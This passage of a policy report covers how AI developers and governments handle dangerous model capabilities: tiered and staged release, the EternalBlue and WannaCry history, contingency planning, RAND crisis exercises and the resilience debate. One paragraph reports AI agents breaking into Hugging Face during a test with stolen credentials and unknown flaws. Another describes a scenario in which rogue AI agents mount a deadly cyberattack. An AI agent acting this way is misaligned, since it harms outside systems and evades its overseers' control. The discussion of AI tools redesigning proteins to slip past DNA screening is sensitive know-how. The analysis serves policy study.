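These benefits are greatest for the organisations that Glasswing left out, but they don't show that an immediate release is best. A defender who gets GLM-5.3 on the same day as the attackers still has to find flaws, fix them and install the fixes, while an attacker has to find only one exploitable flaw. That defender would be better off with supervised access to the model a few months earlier and the weights later. Either approach is better than a closed programme that never reaches that defender.

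### Tiered release

Tiered release is meant to provide this earlier access by giving different users different levels of capability. Anthropic widened its scheme on 6 October, about five weeks after the weights of GLM-5.3 came out. It now has three tiers for security professionals. Users in all three can access its most capable models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, and have fewer requests blocked than ordinary customers do. Glasswing members move into one of these tiers, Specialized Access. The public gets the models Anthropic sells openly, with the safeguards on.

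Such a scheme depends on checking who the applicants are. Checks strict enough to keep out criminals who have registered a security company also exclude small organisations that cannot easily prove what they do. Distillers ran tens of thousands of fraudulent Claude accounts, which shows how persistent applicants can be. If the company approves the wrong customer, it can cut off their access later.

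Zhipu staggered access, giving it to security partners first and then to everyone. Under the assumptions of the worked example, two extra weeks would reduce the share of exposed machines at a four-month lag from 54% to 39%. That would be a good result for a short delay, but only if the partners were software makers who spent the two weeks fixing their products. Anthropic says a serious fix takes about two weeks to write on average, which would leave users no time to install it.

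A longer hold would help more, although a company that waits alone risks losing customers to one that doesn't. Toner would accept a temporary delay of this kind. She notes that many people who call for non-proliferation turn out, when pressed, to want open releases delayed by a year or two, which is fairly close to her own position. But a year is longer than the current lag, so a delay of that length would need most of the leading open-weight developers to agree.

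Restrictions on closed models should also loosen as open models catch up. American limits on satellite images work this way. Once GLM-5.3 was freely available, keeping Mythos Preview from a small hospital's security staff protected very little. Keeping them from a much stronger model like GPT-6 Astra may still be worthwhile for some months. A developer could announce in advance that it will open each tier when an independent test finds a comparable open-weight model, so that the defenders last in line for access know they won't wait indefinitely.

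Anthropic wants governments to independently test sufficiently capable models, including the successors to GLM-5.3. The results would have to come sooner than they did for GLM-5.3 to affect a release. CAISI published its assessment of that model on 17 September, 34 days after Zhipu announced it and about 20 days after it became available to download. To advise on the release, CAISI would have needed access in July, and Zhipu, a Chinese company, had no obligation to provide it.

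## Planning for the period after control is lost

Defenders will seldom have finished preparing when a dangerous capability gets out, so they also need a plan for afterwards. The US National Security Agency (NSA) faced this problem in 2017 with EternalBlue, an exploit that let an intruder take over a Windows computer through its network file-sharing feature. According to The Next Web (2017), the agency had considered how much damage EternalBlue could do if it got out, but kept using it.

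In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools it had taken from the NSA. The following January it advertised dozens more, showing the files' names but not their contents. Russo, of Indiana University, infers from the timing that the NSA realised what it had lost and warned Microsoft. The Washington Post, citing unnamed people, later reported the same thing, according to Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*.

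| Date in 2017 | Event | Days from Microsoft's patch |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January | The Shadow Brokers advertise the stolen tools | 66 before |
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a patch | 0 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 after |
| 12 May | The WannaCry attack begins | 59 after |
| 27 June | The NotPetya attack begins | 105 after |

Because of the warning, Microsoft had a patch ready a month before anyone published the exploit. But many computer owners did not install it, and WannaCry, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, encrypted files and demanded payment, still infected more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries. According to Tripwire, a security company, Microsoft had also written patches for two old versions of Windows that it no longer supported, but had not released them. Britain's National Audit Office found that every infected health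 service organisation was running an unpatched or unsupported version of Windows.

Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, thought the NSA had done its job by telling Microsoft about the flaw, but he complained that no senior official told the public how serious it was. Officials had a reason to keep quiet at first, because a loud warning would have shown criminals where to look. That reason mostly disappeared on 14 April, when anyone could download the exploit, and officials then had 28 days to warn the public before WannaCry. Microsoft's own message was confusing. On the day the files were published, the company first said that only reporters had contacted it about them, and then that it had already fixed most of the flaws (emptywheel, 2017).

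NotPetya did more damage with fewer infections. Russian military hackers spread it through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. Once inside a company, the malware also stole passwords and used them to enter patched machines, so one unpatched computer could endanger a whole network. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers. It recovered the records that controlled its network only because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected one copy before the attack.

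### Deciding whether to keep a flaw

When an American agency finds a flaw that isn't publicly known, officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw secret for spying. The government published the charter for this process in November 2017, a few months after NotPetya. The agency submits the flaw, and other agencies with an interest in it say whether they agree with the proposed decision. If they cannot agree, a board drawn from about ten departments and agencies votes. They consider how widely people use the product, how likely a rival is to find the flaw, whether users would install a patch, and what intelligence the government would lose. Every year, the board reconsiders each flaw it has kept secret.

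This procedure is reasonable, but it is a policy that no outsider can enforce, and the government can exempt a flaw by agreement with a foreign partner or a seller. The board also has to guess how long a flaw will stay secret, since someone else may find or steal it.

The process also ends too early. Its members can tell Microsoft about a flaw, but they can't make a hospital install the patch. The process covers only flaws that the government holds, so companies don't have to submit the ones they find, including those from Anthropic's Project Glasswing. And if an AI model that finds such flaws gets out, there is no single manufacturer to warn.

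### What a contingency plan contains

A plan for losing control of a capability should specify which event triggers it and who then makes decisions. It should also cover how to confirm what was lost, whom to warn, which emergency defences to use, what to tell rivals, and how to review the response. The table illustrates these steps for three events and is not an existing government plan.

| Step | A rival announces parity | A thief takes model weights | A developer openly releases a dangerous model |
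|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Tests or intelligence make the claim credible | Evidence that a usable copy has left the company | Tests show that the model passes a danger level set in advance |
| Decision-maker | A senior national security official | The same official, with the company's head of security | The head of the cyber or health agency, depending on the danger |
| Confirmation | Which tasks the rival's system can do | Which files the thief has, and whether the thief can run them | What the model does without safeguards, and on what hardware |
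| Notice | Allies | Allies and the thief's likely targets | Everyone who needs to act |
| Emergency defences | Finish urgent repairs and give more defenders access | Cut off the intruder and protect likely targets | Give defenders the best closed models and isolate machines that nobody can patch |
| Message to rivals | Propose exchanging test results and accident warnings | Warn a suspected state not to use the model or pass it on | Ask the developer's government to delay similar releases |
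| Review | Whether estimates of the lead were wrong | How the thief got in | Which repairs should have come first |

A theft, an open release and a rival's announcement differ most in how much secrecy helps. After a theft, investigators may want to watch the intruder for a few days before revealing that they know. A government that steals a model also has a reason to guard it, so the number of attackers may stay small for a while. After an open release, nobody gains from silence, and a useful warning tells hospitals, banks and utilities exactly what to do. A rival's announcement is probably the least urgent of the three and may be false, so confirming it matters more than responding quickly.

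The trigger for a warning shouldn't require certainty that the threat is real. Suppose a warning costs companies $50 million in overtime and interrupted work, and would prevent $1 billion of damage if the threat is real. It is worth issuing if the chance of a real threat is above 5%. False alarms also do harm beyond this expense, because people who have reacted to several may ignore the next warning.

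Officials who aren't yet sure what has happened should start with steps they can reverse. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 after 19 days, and a hospital can reconnect a machine it has taken offline. Some other responses are as permanent as the publication or theft of weights, which nobody can reliably recall. A government cannot take back the technical details of a flaw once it has published them, or undo an attack on a rival's data centre if it wrongly blamed the rival for a theft. A leading company that publishes its own weights in response to a rival's release cannot reliably recall them either.

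### Avoid, defend and remedy

Many of the useful steps have nothing to do with the AI model itself. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, call these steps adaptation, meaning changes in the rest of society that reduce the harm from a capability, however far it has spread. They describe a chain of events in which somebody develops a capability, others obtain it, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Restrictions on models act on the first two links. Adaptation acts on the rest:

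- Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive.
- Defence stops a use that does occur from causing the initial harm.
- Remedy limits the wider effects once the initial harm has occurred.

Suppose criminals use an open model to attack a hospital. Police cooperation between countries could help avoid such attacks, because criminals who expect to be caught may not try. The hospital can defend itself by installing patches and watching for intruders. It can prepare a remedy by keeping copies of its records offline and training its staff to work on paper. If avoidance halves the number of attacks, defence stops 80% of the rest, and remedy halves the damage from those that succeed, 5% of the original harm remains. This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, but Maersk's backups failed along with its computers because nearly all of them were on the same network.

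The same framework works for biology. A criminal who wanted to build a virus might need to order pieces of its DNA from a company. Avoidance includes DNA-synthesis screening, in which the company compares each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. Defence includes detecting an outbreak early, wearing masks, cleaning indoor air and, if vaccines arrive in time, vaccinating people, so that fewer catch the disease. Remedy includes treatment and spare hospital beds.

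Screening has gaps. A customer can split an order between two companies so that neither sees enough to be suspicious. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software often missed the DNA that encodes them. After the software's makers updated it, most of the screening tools caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. If each design independently has a 3% chance of getting through, someone who orders ten has a 26% chance that at least one does. But the company would probably have flagged the other nine, which should prompt questions about the customer.

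Many companies that sell synthetic DNA screen orders voluntarily, so customers can look for one that doesn't. Britain's 2024 screening guidance is voluntary. The American framework from the same year applied to buyers with federal research funding, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

Bernardi and colleagues also describe a three-step cycle for keeping up with new capabilities, and they call the capacity to carry it out "resilience". Society first identifies and assesses the risks, then identifies and assesses possible responses, then puts the chosen ones into practice and measures how well they work. The results feed into the next assessment.

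With EternalBlue, the NSA and Microsoft completed the first two steps in about two months, but much of the world failed at the third. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives other reasons to expect trouble at the third step, such as ignorance of the risk, too little money or staff, and poor coordination between countries. It took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after people widely understood them. Road safety is a more hopeful example. The paper points out that seatbelts, speed limits and changing attitudes to drunk driving helped to bring down road deaths from around 1970, even though the number of vehicles kept rising. That also took decades, whereas open AI models have recently caught up with the leading models in months.

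### What crisis exercises have found

Officials can look for gaps in their plans by acting out a crisis. RAND has done this in its "Day After" series, in which participants usually play senior officials advising the American president. Girven counts 52 sessions over about a year, covering nine scenarios. In a typical two-hour session, participants get a briefing on a crisis, discuss what to do, and then get worse or unexpected news.

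| Exercise | Participants | Crisis | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 50 people in four sessions | An unexplained cyberattack turns out to be the work of rogue AI agents | Officials need to know quickly who is responsible |
| Two Moonshots | Six sessions | China starts a $200 billion AI project, then an American company says it has reached human-level AI | Officials need to judge whether technical claims are true |
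| Viral Uplift | 119 people in ten sessions | An AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic | Early warning of disease is the top priority |
| FlowGPT | 15 to 20 senior officials in each of three countries | Criminals exploit a government-backed model, then an equally capable open one appears | Governments need to agree in advance what counts as a crisis |

In the first exercise described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. If China was responsible, participants wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work closely with China to shut it out of networks, but they could not do both. They agreed on some actions that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating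 data centres that might be compromised. But they had no detailed plan for finding infected systems and switching them off, and thought the government had not done the work needed to write one.

A real incident supports the finding about attribution. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, using what CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes as stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws. The attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Participants in the exercise also waited about a week for attribution.

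The second exercise most closely resembles a rival announcing parity. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants disagreed about whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. Participants who worried more about the technology itself were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. A better test of the rival's model would not settle this disagreement, which is partly about what happens later.

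*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports another disagreement, over whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people likely to misuse them. In the scenario, several governments and other groups also race to obtain similar biological weapons, so participants wanted better intelligence as well as better disease surveillance.

The FlowGPT exercise, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France, most closely resembles the recent history of open-weight models. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) explains that governments at first had some influence over the imaginary developer because they had funded it, but lost that influence because of an open-weight competitor. Participants spent time arguing about whether they were facing a national crisis, and had no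 independent way to test the developer's claims. They found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence, which fits what happened after the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue.

In spring 2025, Canada's government also took part in such an exercise, a full-day session that the Canadian think tank CIGI ran with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* draws on that session and urges governments to start assessing the hardest scenarios immediately.

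Role-play is good at revealing missing information and unclear responsibilities. If several groups who have never met get stuck at the same point, a real government probably would too. Role-play is much weaker evidence of how likely the crisis is or whether a proposed response would work, because the designers decide what happens and participants can ask for a new agency or an early-warning system without having to fund it. Only 17 of the 50 people in the Robot Insurgency exercises were current or former government officials, and in one session nine of the 12 participants were junior analysts.

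A hospital that disconnects its computers for a day as a drill finds out whether it has the paper forms it needs and whether staff can use them. Before WannaCry, the British health department had a plan for cyberattacks but had not tested it with local organisations. When the attack came, it wasn't immediately clear who should lead the response.

### Existing powers in the United States and Britain

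Under a 2016 US presidential directive, the FBI leads the investigation of a serious cyberattack, part of the Department of Homeland Security helps victims recover, and the intelligence agencies support both. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed officials to add AI to the government's instructions for handling cyber incidents. These arrangements would help after an attack, but they don't cover what to do when a dangerous model appears, before anyone has used it.

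The president also has strong legal powers, but few of them work against an openly released model. Export controls can restrict an American company, as they did Anthropic in June, and the Defense Production Act lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers'. Neither applies to a model that a Chinese developer has posted on its website. The law behind most American sanctions lets the president block many dealings with foreigners but exempts "informational materials". In 2020 courts relied partly on that exemption to stop President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. It is unclear whether the exemption also protects model weights, and even a valid ban would not remove copies from other countries.

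The government may also lack the information it needs to use these powers. California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires developers to report serious safety incidents, but it counts the theft of model weights only if someone is killed or injured. Someone could therefore steal a company's best model without the company having to report it under that part of the law. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced a bill that includes a system for tracking AI incidents and a federal process for reporting flaws in AI systems. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a meeting on steps the government could take without knowing exactly how AI will develop. Participants broadly agreed about the dangers but not about what "artificial general intelligence" means, which is a good reason to base triggers on particular abilities.

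Britain's broadest emergency power is in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make temporary regulations in an emergency if existing law isn't enough. These regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. The government did not use this power even during the Covid pandemic. The power could help ministers keep hospitals running after an attack, but a flaw-finding model remains dangerous for much longer than 30 days.

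British ministers responded quickly to Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, writing to business leaders eight days later. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that the letter of 15 April made executives' responsibility explicit and pointed them to the government's basic security standards and its early-warning service. But a hospital whose old scanner cannot take updates needs money for a new one, not just advice. A government bill from November 2025 would go further than the letter by making more companies report serious cyber incidents within 24 hours.

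Both governments are better prepared for an ordinary cyberattack than for an open model that makes many attacks possible. Neither appears to have published a plan specifying which test result would trigger an emergency response to such a model, or who would lead that response. They may have secret plans, but hospital managers would not know what to do under them.

### Resilience or prevention

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think governments should put resilience first. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a policy that keeps dangerous AI away from people depends on a single chokepoint. If someone finds a much cheaper way to train models, the policy fails everywhere at once, and a society that relied on it will have few other defences. Like Toner, they expect the controls to become more intrusive. A government that starts by delaying one company's model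 may end up licensing research and banning open weights.

Kapoor and Narayanan draw their evidence mainly from software. For years, anyone has been able to download automatic tools that find flaws at a scale no human could match. Defenders used the same tools, often with better access to the code, and software became safer. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were rough, and that teenagers could once take major websites offline. They accept that delaying access may help for a short time, but they want most of the effort to go into helping schools, hospitals, power companies and small agencies defend themselves, and into paying people who report flaws.

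They are replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view that AI will change the economy slowly but not their view of its dangers. He thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because its developers cannot predict what a new model will be able to do, and that this can justify stopping companies from selling some models. The surprise over Mythos Preview supports his point about prediction but also makes his remedy harder to apply, since officials would have to identify the danger before release.

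Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that a country's long-run success depends on the benefit it gets from AI minus the harm from accidents and misuse. A country that reaches advanced AI second but suffers slightly less damage could eventually do better than the country that got there first. This case for resilience should appeal even to a government that mainly wants to beat its rivals.

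The strength of this argument depends on how much harm AI does relative to its benefits. Suppose AI brings the leader benefits of 100 a year and harm of 95. A rival with the same benefits but 5% less harm has a net gain of 9.75 a year, while the leader's is 5. If the rival starts seven months later, its total net gain overtakes the leader's about 14 months after the leader began. If the harm to the leader is only 20, the rival's net gain is 81 a year against the leader's 80, and catching up takes about 47 years. Being first therefore matters more when the harm is small, and resilience is decisive in Jackson's sense only if AI does nearly as much harm as good.

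Jackson's practical advice doesn't depend on that calculation. He wants power and water companies to keep a way to operate without AI, and data centres to be able to stop one customer's system without switching off everybody's. Companies could also limit how many actions an AI agent can take in an hour, so that one mistaken order for a part doesn't become thousands. But each company pays for its own protection while others share the benefit, so many will probably spend too little unless governments require or subsidise it. Kapoor and Narayanan say that governments have neglected resilience because it needs money, legislation and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict an AI company.

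The most serious objection concerns harms that spread faster than anyone can respond. Software makers can send a patch around the world in a day, but a vaccine must be tested, manufactured and administered. The first fully tested Covid vaccine was approved nearly 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. An outbreak that starts with 100 unnoticed infections and doubles every five days will reach about 100 million infections after 100 days if nothing slows it. Detecting it 20 days earlier means the response begins with a sixteenth as many infections. This supports the Viral Uplift participants' demand for early warning, but a virus that spreads before anyone has symptoms could still reach many people.

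Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker needs more than information from an AI model. The attacker also needs materials, equipment and the skill to use them, so governments can intervene by screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials. This is a good answer as long as getting and using these things remains difficult, but it means their version of resilience includes supply-side controls. Their disagreement with Thompson is then partly about whether to restrict the model or the materials. Restricting materials interferes with far fewer people, since most users of an AI model will never order DNA.

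The case for putting resilience first is strong for cyberattacks, because capable open models already exist and most damage to computers is repairable. It is weaker for engineered pandemics. Governments can improve screening and disease surveillance without first agreeing whether to restrict AI models. But if tests showed that a model could help a beginner make a pandemic virus, it would be reckless to release its weights and rely on defences that might be too slow.
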